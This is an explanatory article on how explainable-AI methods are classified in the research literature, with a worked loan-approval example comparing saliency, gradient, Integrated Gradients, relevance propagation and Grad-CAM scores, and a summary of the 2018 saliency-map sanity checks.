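# How methods of explaining AI decisions are classified: saliency, examples, rules and feature removal

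## What explanation methods do and the distinctions most reviewers share

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to help people understand why a trained model gives the outputs it gives. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and often one input, and returns something a person can read or view, such as a coloured image, a few past cases or an if-then rule. Researchers have proposed so many of these methods that reviewers now regularly publish taxonomies, which sort them into types. The taxonomies differ, sometimes even on where a single well-known method belongs, but they share a few basic distinctions.

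These methods are needed because of how models are made. A model takes input features, such as the columns of a loan application or the pixels of a scan, and turns them into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training algorithm changes these numbers step by step until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody has to write down a reason for any decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. If a model had only a few parameters, a patient reader could still work out what training had produced, but general-purpose AI models have billions or trillions. These models also spread information across many neurons, so researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A model that is this hard to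 interpret is usually called a black box.

People affected by a black box tend to want more than its verdict. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a proposal for describing all explanation methods in one framework, begins with a loan applicant whom an automated system has turned down, and who wants to know why, whether the refusal was fair and what would have to change. Explanations can matter even when the verdict is welcome. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two applicants who are identical except that they belong to different protected groups. Both get their loans, so a comparison of outcomes finds nothing wrong. Yet the model counts debt more heavily against one of them and income more generously in favour of the other, and only an account of how the model reached its two answers would bring that out. (Popoola and Sheppard also argue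 that explanations added after training can never certify that a model is fair, so the account would be a lead and not a proof.)

To produce such an account, some methods need only to run the model on inputs the user chooses and record the outputs. Others read the model's internal numbers, and some also need its training data. The explanations they produce vary just as much. Zhong, drawing on older work in philosophy and psychology, describes an explanation as both a process of finding and selecting information and a product that answers somebody's question. This double meaning causes trouble in a taxonomy because a reviewer can sort methods by either one. Zhong also distinguishes the product from its effect. A computed heatmap is candidate evidence, and only observing people can show whether it helps them understand anything.

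Writers also disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. Some treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some hold the reverse, and others use the two words interchangeably. This disagreement has little effect on how methods are classified.

### Three shared distinctions

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Timo Speith, a researcher at Saarland University, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose, contain or refer to taxonomies of explanation methods. Speith found only three distinctions shared by the whole group: local or global, post-hoc or built-in, and model-agnostic or model-specific. Speith qualifies this in a footnote, which says that "most" of the papers make these distinctions "in some form". Four years later, Zhong still names them as the usual way to organise the field.

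A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives a standard example of each. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is local. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model holds only near that input. A partial dependence plot is global. It shows how the model's average output changes as one feature, such as income, varies across its possible values. Some reviewers add intermediate levels. Speith mentions a "cohort" level for a group of similar cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for reading tissue slides, adds a level for a region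 or a whole slide, which makes sense where one input is an image of billions of pixels.

An explanation can be built into a model or produced post-hoc, by a separate method applied to a model that has already been trained. The standard example of a built-in explanation is a decision tree. The tree is a series of questions about the input in which each answer determines the next question, so the path an applicant takes through it is both the computation and the explanation. Many papers call such models ante-hoc, intrinsic or transparent. Grad-CAM, for instance, is a post-hoc method that uses the gradients of an image network (how sharply its output responds to small changes in its internal signals) to draw a heatmap over the regions that counted most towards the output. Because the heatmap is separate from the network's computation, it can misrepresent that computation, which the path through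 a tree cannot do.

According to Speith, the common reason for using post-hoc methods is that simple models do not usually predict as accurately as opaque ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Speith cites as the main dissenter, holds that most if not all problems have a satisfactory solution with built-in explanations, given enough time and expertise. She argues for such models above all where the stakes are high.

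The line between the two is also less sharp than in the textbook case. Many modern networks compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Innani and colleagues count these as built-in because the network produces them as part of its own computation. A stricter definition reserves the term for models designed to be understandable. It would exclude a large network with attention, because its designers added attention to improve its predictions.

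The remaining distinction is how much access to the model a method needs. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works with any model, whereas a model-specific method depends on the internals of one kind of model. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a comparison of image networks with human gaze, again uses LIME as its model-agnostic example, and uses layer-wise relevance propagation as its model-specific one. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a neural network's output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the neurons that contributed, until every pixel has a share. Because this procedure needs layers, it cannot simply be applied to a different kind of model.

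Post-hoc methods are not always model-agnostic, though the two terms are easy to confuse. *A Causal Argumentation Method* attributes the popularity of post-hoc techniques to "their model-agnostic nature", but its own example of a model-specific method, the saliency map for neural networks, is also post-hoc. How often the two properties occur together depends on the field. In pathology, Innani and colleagues find that most methods are post-hoc, local and model-specific. Some methods fall between model-specific and model-agnostic. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that works only on decision trees, which makes it model-specific. But a user can fit a tree that imitates another model and apply the tool to that tree, which in effect explains the other model if the imitation is close enough. The paper calls this "conditionally" model-agnostic.

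Innani and colleagues say that a method's position on one of the three distinctions does not fix its position on the others. Speith mostly agrees, but says that the choice between agnostic and specific arises only for post-hoc methods. Speith seems to be right, because the path through a decision tree belongs to that tree, and it makes little sense to ask whether it would work with any other model. The choice between local and global does arise for built-in explanations, as large trees show.

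### Open to inspection and still opaque

A small decision tree is about as understandable as a model can be, but Speith (2022) warns that models of this kind lose this advantage as they grow. With enough rules or parameters, they become black boxes and may need post-hoc methods to explain them. Lipton (2016) had already made a similar point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and suggested that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

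Lipton's reasoning depends on the difference between the total size of a tree and the length of one path through it. If every path consists of twenty yes-or-no questions, a loan officer can read one applicant's twenty answers in a minute. But the whole tree may have 2²⁰ endings, a little over a million, and nobody can hold those in mind or say in general what sort of applicant the tree would reject. The same model can therefore be clear locally and opaque globally. This problem also arises in practice, and *ReasonX* gives the size of decision trees as a reason why people need a tool for reasoning about them. Calling an explanation "built-in" therefore describes its origin and doesn't guarantee that a person can follow it.

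Speith also cautions that someone who can read all the weights of a deep neural network has, in one sense, a transparent model, yet most likely one that is "not remotely understandable". Speith therefore prefers the term "ante-hoc" to "transparent". There are now much larger examples than there were in 2022. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the Chinese company released the model's weights in November 2026. The model's public page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with enough storage can download and inspect them, but they come with no explanation of what each one means.

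Access to a model's internals is still useful. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can observe and alter the internal states of an artificial network far more readily than those of a brain, and model-specific methods depend on this access. But they warn in the same survey that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

### One loan decision, explained four ways

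The familiar types of explanation are easiest to compare on a model with nothing hidden in it. Take a lender whose model looks at three yes-or-no features:

- A: the applicant has a high income
- B: the applicant has no past default
- C: the applicant has been in long employment

Each feature has the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The model approves the loan if B holds and at least one of A and C holds:

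approve = B and (A or C)

Three of the eight possible kinds of applicant get a loan. The applicant in question has A = B = C = 1 and is one of them.

Because the rule is written out, anyone can check an explanation against it. The rule deliberately accepts either a high income or long employment, and this applicant has both, which is one more qualification than the model requires. Suppose the applicant cannot see the rule and asks why the answer was yes.

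From a heatmap or score list, the applicant might learn that the clean repayment record counted most towards the approval, and that income and employment each counted less. A similar past case would be an earlier customer with a high income, no default and long employment who also got a loan. A rule could be that the lender approves applicants with no past default and a high income. In a removal test, someone runs the model again with a feature withheld, here by setting it to 0, and finds that the model refuses the loan when B is removed but still approves it when only A is removed.

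All four are reasonable answers, and introductions to the subject often list them together as heatmaps, examples, rules and feature removal. The first three give the applicant a score list, a past case or a rule, whereas feature removal is a way of getting information out of the model and leaves open what the applicant will receive. The lender could report the results of the removal test as they are, or turn them into a score list, which would then belong under both heatmaps and feature removal.

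Specialists' lists have the same mixture. Innani and colleagues sort their field's methods into five families, based on backpropagation, perturbation, features, concepts and examples. Backpropagation (sending a signal backwards through a network) and perturbation (altering the input and watching the output) are ways of obtaining information, while features, concepts and examples are what an explanation is made of. Innani and colleagues put the widely used method SHAP in the feature family, but it scores each feature by comparing the model's output with and without it, so on that description it could just as well have gone under perturbation. Popoola and Sheppard avoid this overlap by treating the type of explanation as a separate dimension, next to the three shared distinctions, and listing only things that a user might receive. Their list includes feature importances, counterfactuals (changed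 inputs that would have led to a different output), rules, examples and concepts, but not removal.

Classifying explanations by output alone keeps the list clean, but it groups together methods that work differently. Two methods can produce similar lists of scores, one by withholding features and the other by reading gradients inside the network. Zhong accepts that a hybrid method can carry several valid labels and asks for a record of the steps behind them. This leaves open whether heatmaps, examples, rules and feature removal belong on one list, or whether some describe what the user gets and others describe how the method found it.

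## How reviewers have sorted the methods

Whether heatmaps, examples, rules and feature removal belong on one list depends on what the list sorts by, and reviewers have made different choices. Speith reviewed eleven papers and found four approaches. One paper sorts methods by how they work, one sorts them by what they return, five place each method on several independent scales, and four combine all of these in a single tree. Speith did not intend the review to be systematic, so these proportions mean little, but the four approaches are useful for telling surveys apart.

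### By mechanism or by result

In what Speith calls a functioning-based taxonomy, a method's place depends on how it gets information out of the model. The example is a taxonomy that Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller published in 2019, and Speith takes three mechanisms from it:

- Local perturbation: the method changes the input slightly and records how the output responds.
- Leveraging structure: the method uses properties of one kind of model, such as the gradients of a neural network.
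- Meta-explanation: the method collects explanations that other methods have produced and combines them, in the hope that the result will be better than any one of them.

Speith adds architecture modification, which simplifies a complex model by changing its structure, and example extraction. Both come from a 2020 survey by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

A result-based taxonomy groups methods by what they return. Speith gives this approach three categories: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. The loan applicant might receive a score for each of the three features, a small model that imitates the lender's, or the file of a similar customer. One example, the taxonomy by McDermid and colleagues (2021), mostly follows this approach but has no category for surrogates. Speith thinks the approach suits people who have to choose a method for an application, because they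 usually know what their users need. Scores and examples require little background, while surrogates are more for people who know how to probe a model. The functioning-based approach is more useful to researchers developing new methods.

Methods grouped together under one approach can be separated under the other. Perturbation can produce feature scores or a surrogate, and a surrogate can come from perturbation or from the model's internal structure. Speith concludes that both approaches are needed to describe a method adequately.

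Both examples mix the two approaches. Samek and Müller include a category for surrogates, which Speith leaves out of the functioning-based approach because a surrogate is a product. McDermid and colleagues divide feature importance by mechanism, into perturbation-based and gradient-based methods, and they put two well-known methods on the opposite sides of this division from Samek and Müller. Speith lists examples under both approaches, since many ways of finding examples match none of the other mechanisms. Speith also concedes in a footnote that "meta-explanation" could be the name of a product. Reviewers probably mix the approaches because some methods are best known for how they work and others for what they return, and they name each category after whichever stands out.

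### Independent scales

The approach Speith calls conceptual classifies methods along separate dimensions, starting with the three distinctions that nearly all reviewers share: local or global, post-hoc or built-in, and model-agnostic or model-specific. A reviewer can add another dimension without changing the others.

In a 2021 survey, Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo sorted the methods by several criteria, including the type of problem the model solves, such as sorting inputs into classes or predicting a quantity, and the format of the explanation, which can be numbers, rules, text, visuals or a mix. They argue that researchers have paid too little attention to format, and that numerical explanations suit experts better than laypeople.

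The same result can be presented in different formats. The applicant's three scores are a feature-importance result whether the lender prints them as numbers, draws them as bars or puts them into a sentence. Rules look out of place on Vilone and Longo's list of formats, because a rule is a kind of content that the lender could write out as text or draw as a branch of a tree.

Another paper in this group, by Markus Langer and colleagues, connects the dimensions to the people who want explanations. An applicant probably cares about one refusal and needs a local explanation, whereas a regulator wants to prevent discrimination across all applicants. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed more than thirty dimensions. Speith objects that with so many, readers lose the overview, but grants that Sokol and Flach meant to list the attributes a method can have, not to build a taxonomy.

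### Four boxes that overlap

The survey by Arrieta and colleagues uses the mixed approach. Its tree first separates built-in from post-hoc explanations, then divides the post-hoc ones into model-agnostic and model-specific. The bottom level has four boxes: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Three other papers that Speith reviewed have roughly the same four. "Simplification" here means building a surrogate. The name is unfortunate because a reader could easily think it means simplifying the original model, which is architecture modification.

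A method that belongs in one box can also belong in the others, although the side-by-side layout makes them look like alternatives. Simplification is a way of obtaining an explanation, feature relevance is its content, visual is its form and local is its scope.

The loan model shows how easily this happens. Suppose somebody who can't see the lender's rule changes the applicant's three answers one at a time. The model still approves the loan without A (high income) and without C (long employment), but refuses it without B (no past default). The simplest model that fits all four results, including the original approval, is

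approve = B

This is a surrogate, so it goes under simplification. It also gives the clean repayment record a score of 1 and the other two features a score of 0, which is feature relevance. If the lender draws the scores as bars, the explanation is visual. It is also local, because it only holds near this applicant. For someone with a clean record but neither a high income nor long employment, the surrogate predicts approval, but the application would be refused. The procedure is a simpler version of LIME, which Speith gives as an example of a method that could fit all four categories.

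Two of the surveys that use this scheme, by Angelov and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis, added to the problem by leaving visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch. Speith sees no basis for this. A method that draws a heatmap from a network's gradients for one image gives an explanation that is visual, local and model-specific, and Arrieta and colleagues themselves list such methods. Minh and colleagues are unusual in stating that some methods belong in several categories.

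Speith still considers the mixed approach best for newcomers because the surveys that use it cover so many methods. Later in the same paper, however, Speith calls its layout "highly misleading". Both judgments may be right, but newcomers are the least likely to notice the overlap.

### Four problems and eight explanators

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, classified methods separately by purpose and by product. They list four problems that a method can solve and eight "explanators", their word for the kinds of explanation a method can produce. They also record what kind of model each method explains and what kind of data the model takes.

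They define the problems formally, writing b for the black box, D for a dataset and x for one record, such as one applicant.

- Model explanation: find a procedure f that takes b and D and returns an understandable model c_g that imitates b everywhere, so that f(b, D) = c_g. The explanation is then derived from c_g.
- Outcome explanation: find a procedure that returns an understandable model c_l that imitates b locally, and derive from b, c_l and x an explanation e of the output for x.
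- Inspection: find a procedure that returns a representation v of how b behaves, usually a picture, so that f(b, D) = v. Nobody has to be able to make predictions with v.
- Transparent box design: there is no black box. Find a learning procedure that takes D and returns a model c that people can understand in the first place.

In the loan example, the surrogate "approve = B" could serve as an outcome explanation or a model explanation. As an outcome explanation, it is correct for this applicant and for everyone who differs from the applicant in one feature. As a model explanation, it agrees with the lender's model on seven of the eight possible kinds of applicant. Guidotti and colleagues call this agreement with the black box "fidelity" and distinguish it from accuracy, which is agreement with the true outcomes. For model inspection, the lender could plot approval rates over the eight kinds.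 The plot would show that the model approves three quarters of the kinds with a clean record and none of those without, and half of the kinds with a high income and a quarter of those without. The lender's written rule is itself a transparent box.

These are the eight explanators:

- Decision tree: a tree of questions, usually one that imitates the black box.
- Decision rules: if-then statements.
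- Feature importance: the features the black box uses, with their weights.
- Salient mask: a highlight over the decisive parts of an image or text.
- Sensitivity analysis: an evaluation of how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output.
- Partial dependence plot: a chart of the output against a small number of features.
- Prototype selection: an example very similar to the case in question, which the user receives along with the output.
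- Neuron activation: a record of which neurons respond strongly to particular inputs.

Most of these explanators are things a user could receive, but sensitivity analysis is a procedure, so the list still mixes the two. The survey has no explanator for feature removal. The closest match is the "Random" column in its summary table, which marks methods that need random perturbations or permutations of the data. That column would not mark a method that removes features without randomness, such as setting the applicant's features to 0 one after another.

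Four problems and eight explanators make 32 possible combinations, but the 54 methods in the summary table occupy only 14 of them. All five salient-mask methods are under outcome explanation, and all three prototype methods are under transparent box design. The table therefore has no example of using a prototype to explain a black box's decision, as a lender would do by looking up a similar past customer.

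Salient masks also don't fit well under outcome explanation, which by definition requires a local model that imitates the black box. A heatmap isn't such a model, because it can't be run on a new image. The definition seems to have been written with surrogates like LIME in mind.

The survey is more careful about which methods are model-agnostic, judging each by what it needs from the model, whatever its inventors intended. Trepan's inventors presented it in 1996 as a way to explain neural networks by building decision trees. But it only sends inputs to the network and reads its outputs, which would work with any black box, so Guidotti and colleagues mark it as general.

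### Fourteen kinds of output

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations, and for that they needed to know what kinds of explanation there were. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 papers that introduce an explanation method. They kept the four problems from the 2018 survey and expanded the list of explanators. Unlike most reviewers, they deliberately ignored how a method constructs its explanation and looked only at the output. Their fourteen types are below, with the share of the 312 papers in each:

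- Feature importance (27%): a list of scores, one per feature.
- Heatmap (21%): scores laid out in two or more dimensions, for instance over an image.
- Localization (21%): a yes-or-no marking of what matters, such as a box around part of an image.
- Text (12%): an explanation in ordinary language.
- Prototypes (11%): representative examples or parts of them, including nearest neighbours and influential training examples.
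- Disentanglement (10%): an internal representation whose separate components may each have a meaning.
- Graph (9%): a network of nodes and links.
- Decision rules (7%): logical rules, including sets and tables of them.
- Representation synthesis (5%): artificial images or other data that show what the model has learned to represent.
- Representation visualization (5%): charts of the model's internal representations.
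- White-box model (5%): a model that serves as its own explanation, such as a linear regression.
- Feature plot (4%): a chart of how features relate to each other or to the output, such as a partial dependence plot.
- Decision tree (4%): a tree with a condition at each node.
- Other (4%).

The shares add up to 145%, so the average paper falls into about one and a half types. Nauta and colleagues say that the types are not mutually exclusive. For example, they list the original LIME paper under both feature importance, for its scores, and localization, for the image patches it picks out.

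Other reviewers would put the first three types together as saliency or feature scores. Nauta and colleagues separated types only if they expected to need different measures to evaluate them, which makes sense for a review of evaluation. For example, somebody can check whether a box around a tumour is in the right place, but a list of scores also has an order to check. A reviewer with a different purpose would have less reason to separate these types.

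They don't count counterfactual explanations as a type. In their view, a counterfactual answers a different question, but the answer still takes one of the forms on the list. The lender could tell the applicant in a sentence that a past default would have led to a refusal, or show the file of an imaginary applicant with a default. The first would be text, and the second would probably count as a prototype. Removal is missing from the list for a similar reason, since it is a way of constructing an explanation rather than a form the explanation takes. Elsewhere, the review describes using removal to test explanations. Researchers delete the features with the highest scores and check whether the output changes as much as the scores imply.

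Both surveys use the same four problems, so their collections can be compared, and they differ greatly. Model explanation accounts for 22 of the 54 methods (41%) in the 2018 table, but only 5% of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Outcome explanation accounts for 13% of the methods in the table and 64% of the papers. Trees and rules make up more than half of the 2018 table, but at most 11% of the newer collection.

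The two surveys drew on different literature. The table by Guidotti and colleagues lists only the main references, goes back to 1994 and consists mostly of methods for tabular data. In the later review, three quarters of the papers explain neural networks, and images are the most common type of data. Reviewers' categories depend partly on the papers they collect, which helps explain why Guidotti and colleagues have separate categories for trees and rules but only a few for scores, while the later review divides scores three ways.

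In the later review, "built-in" does not always mean transparent. Nauta and colleagues find built-in interpretability in 49% of the papers but transparent box design in only 13%. Like Innani and colleagues, they count attention mechanisms as built-in. They also count constraints on training, and neither is enough to make a network a transparent box.

### Taxonomies drawn from other taxonomies

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 70 surveys of explainable AI, described over 50 of them in detail and merged their concepts into one taxonomy. It distinguishes the explanandum (what needs explaining, usually a model), the explanator (here the part of a system that provides the explanation) and the metrics for judging the result. For the metrics, they adapted an existing division into tests with users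 in a real application, tests with people on simpler tasks and tests without people. They then classified more than 50 methods to show that the taxonomy works in practice.

Schwalbe and Finzel found that the more detailed collections each had features that none of the others had. They also complain that many taxonomies serve only to divide a survey into chapters. This would explain much of the trouble with overlapping categories. A survey writer normally wants to cover each method in one place, and so has to decide whether LIME, for example, belongs in the chapter on surrogates or the one on feature scores. Schwalbe and Finzel were collecting properties of methods, so they didn't have to decide.

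In a survey that same year, Francesco Bodria and colleagues instead divided methods by the type of data the model works on and then, within each type, by the explanation the user receives. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, the survey covers more than 60 methods for images, text and tables. This arrangement allows a heatmap over a scan and a list of scores for a loan application to have separate names without implying that they differ in principle, but a method that works on all three kinds of data has to appear three times.

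### Where the four familiar types end up

The table shows where heatmaps and scores, examples, rules and removal would fall in eight schemes. The entries for the first four follow Speith's account. The last two schemes are from 2026. One of them is from *CoAX* (2026), a paper about how people interpret explanations, which lists explanation types with typical methods for each.

| Scheme | Heatmaps and scores | Examples | Rules | Removal |
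|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and Müller | No class; they can come from any of the three mechanisms | No class | No class | Closest: local perturbation |
| McDermid and colleagues | Feature importance | Examples | No class | Closest: perturbation-based feature importance |
| Vilone and Longo (by format) | Visual or numerical | No class | Rules | No class |
| Arrieta and colleagues | Feature relevance; visual explanation | Explanation by example, among model-specific methods | Built-in models; simplification if the rules imitate the model | No class |
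| Guidotti and colleagues | Salient mask; feature importance | Prototype selection | Decision rules; decision tree | No class; a column for random perturbation |
| Nauta and colleagues | Heatmap; feature importance; localization | Prototypes | Decision rules; decision tree | No class |
| Popoola and Sheppard | Feature importances | Examples | Rules | No class |
| *CoAX* | Attribution | Example-based | Rule-based | No class |

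Most schemes that sort methods by output have a recognisable place for scores, examples and rules. None of them has a place for removal, except that McDermid and colleagues include it as a subdivision of feature importance. Even the term "perturbation" matches removal only approximately, because perturbing an income can mean changing it slightly, whereas removing it means the model has to do without it. Covert and colleagues proposed a separate framework in which removal defines a class of methods.

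### What recent papers use

Papers from 2026 suggest that the usual scheme is now a version of the conceptual approach that also sorts methods by type of output. Popoola and Sheppard use such a scheme, and under feature attribution they discuss gradient-based methods together with permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Sorting by mechanism would separate the two. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* covers 130 recent papers, and its companion page describes a "Type" dimension as one of the review's new contributions. The types are feature-based, concept-based, contrastive or counterfactual, and sample-based.

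A few papers are not enough to establish how common this scheme is. The pathology review by Innani and colleagues, also from 2026, still sorts methods into five families that mix mechanism with output, as older reviews did.

Reviewers who sort methods by output still disagree about counterfactuals. Popoola and Sheppard treat them as a separate type, while *CoAX* classes them as example-based explanations, as McDermid and colleagues did in 2021. Nauta and colleagues don't recognise them as a type.

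Classification by mechanism continues on a smaller scale, within single types of output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, deal only with methods that divide one prediction into a score for each feature. They describe these methods by five mathematical choices:

- the value function, which says what quantity the features are sharing out;
- the reference, an input that stands for the absence of information;
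- the path that leads from the reference to the real input;
- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered inputs that the method tries;
- the conservation rule, which says what total the scores must preserve.

Such a scheme can place two methods far apart even when their lists of scores for the loan applicant look identical. For example, setting a missing feature to 0 makes 0 the reference, and a lender who used the average applicant as the reference instead might get different scores from the same model. Sarpong and Commey hold that the scores have meaning only relative to such choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

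## Saliency maps and feature scores

"Saliency" has two meanings in the research on explanations. In the broad sense, a saliency map is any attribution drawn over the input, however it was computed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the term this way, for the whole class of methods that highlight relevant parts of an input. LIME's explanation of a photograph is saliency only in this sense. In the narrow sense, saliency is the technique of computing the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. Sarpong and Commey use this sense, so their tables list saliency in one row and other methods that produce heatmaps in separate rows. A printed list of the loan model's gradients is saliency only in the narrow sense, because it isn't drawn over the input.

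### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

A gradient needs features that can vary continuously, and the loan model's features are all yes or no. The function

f = b(a + c − ac)

agrees with the lender's rule for all eight kinds of applicant and also gives an output for values in between. If a, b and c are independent probabilities that the three statements are true, f is the probability of approval.

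The simplest score for a feature is its gradient:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves slightly. The formula gives b(1 − c) for A (high income), a + c − ac for B (no past default) and b(1 − a) for C (long employment). For the approved applicant, who has all three, the gradients are 0, 1 and 0. Income and employment each score 0 because the other already satisfies that part of the rule. The decision still depends on them, since losing both would mean a refusal.

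Large networks have a similar problem, called saturation. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with the function 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve is nearly flat, with a gradient of only 0.034. A score based on that gradient would make x look almost irrelevant, even though it is the only feature.

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

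gradient × inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, this is exactly what the feature adds to the sum. In other models it is only an approximation, and saturation affects it too.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed Integrated Gradients in 2017. The user first chooses a reference input x′ to stand for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the real input, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

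IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

For the approved applicant and a reference of all zeros, all three features have the value t at each point on the line. The gradient for A is then t(1 − t), which integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. For B it is 2t − t², which integrates to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. C gets 1/6, like A. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference. This property, called completeness, holds for Integrated Gradients in general, because adding up all the small changes along the line gives the total change. Programs approximate the integral with about 20 to 300 steps.

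The three scores differ more clearly when the applicant lacks something. Each cell lists the scores for A, B and C in that order.

| Applicant | Decision | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all three | Approved | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Lacks long employment | Approved | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Has a past default | Refused | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

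In the second row, the gradient × input scores add up to 2 for an output of 1, so they aren't shares of the output. The third row is worse for an applicant who wants to know why they were refused. The default caused the refusal, but B is 0, so multiplying by the input removes the only score that would have shown this. Integrated Gradients also gives a score of 0 to any feature that matches the reference, so black pixels always score 0 when the reference image is black. If the lender used the applicant with all three qualifications as the reference, the scores would be 0, −1 and 0, which would attribute the refusal to the default.

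These scores also depend on the model's output between the inputs that can actually occur. The function b²(a + c − ac) makes the same decision as f for all eight possible inputs, but for the approved applicant the gradient for B doubles to 2, and Integrated Gradients gives 1/12, 5/6 and 1/12. Images have a milder version of this problem. The line from a black image to a photograph begins with very dark copies of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

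### Passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT also go back through the network, but they replace the gradient with rules for dividing credit. Suppose a neuron has a credit of 0.8 and adds up two signals, 3 from one neuron and 1 from another. The basic rule of relevance propagation divides the credit in the ratio 3 to 1, so those neurons get 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer back to the input leaves the total unchanged. But if the signals were 3 and −2.9, they would add up to only 0.1, and the same rule would assign 24 and −23.2. Researchers therefore use variants of the rule, one of which adds a small constant to the sum before dividing by it, and often apply different variants to different layers. Sarpong and Commey note that under some of these rules, a feature the model doesn't depend on can still receive relevance.

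Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT produces scores that add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and its output on a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each neuron's activity changes. If the two signals are 1 and 1 for the reference input and 3 and 1 for the real one, only the first has changed, so it gets all the credit that relevance propagation would have split between them. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs dozens or hundreds.

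Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network, the kind of image network it was designed for, has layers made up of feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the output score over all positions in that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

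heatmap = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose that in Grad-CAM, one map responds to ears and has a weight of 2 for the output "cat", and another responds to grass and has a weight of −1. A position with 3 for ears and 1 for grass gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A position with only grass gets a negative result, which Grad-CAM changes to 0. It then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which is why the heatmaps look blurred. The values belong to regions and don't add up to the output. Averaging a map's gradients to get its weight can also hide information, since positive and negative gradients may cancel out. A later variant, HiResCAM, skips the averaging to make its maps more faithful.

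Grad-CAM can't explain the loan model because the model has no feature maps. The gradient method and Integrated Gradients need only a differentiable function.

### The sanity checks of 2018

A heatmap that convincingly highlights the bird in a photograph might have done so whatever the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this, both based on the idea that an explanation should change when the model does.

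The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map after each step. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. The test also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact. The second test compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised the wrong labels with more than 95% accuracy. On new images, a network trained this way does no better than guessing. Both tests compared the maps by eye and by measuring whether the pixels kept the same order of importance, with and without the signs of the scores.

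The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. In the first test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left. In the second, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked plausible parts of the handwritten digits.

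Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the persistence to multiplication by the input, which lets the image show through whatever the gradient is. Later summaries tend to omit the mixed results. Sarpong and Commey, for example, list both methods as passing. They also cite the 2018 paper as showing that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation passed, but it does not list either among the methods it assessed.

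Adebayo and colleagues also compare the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data, and the two look strikingly similar. They explain why for a network with a single small filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active, and that pattern changes where the image has an edge. Even a random filter therefore produces a map with visible contours, which a viewer may mistake for the model's reasons.

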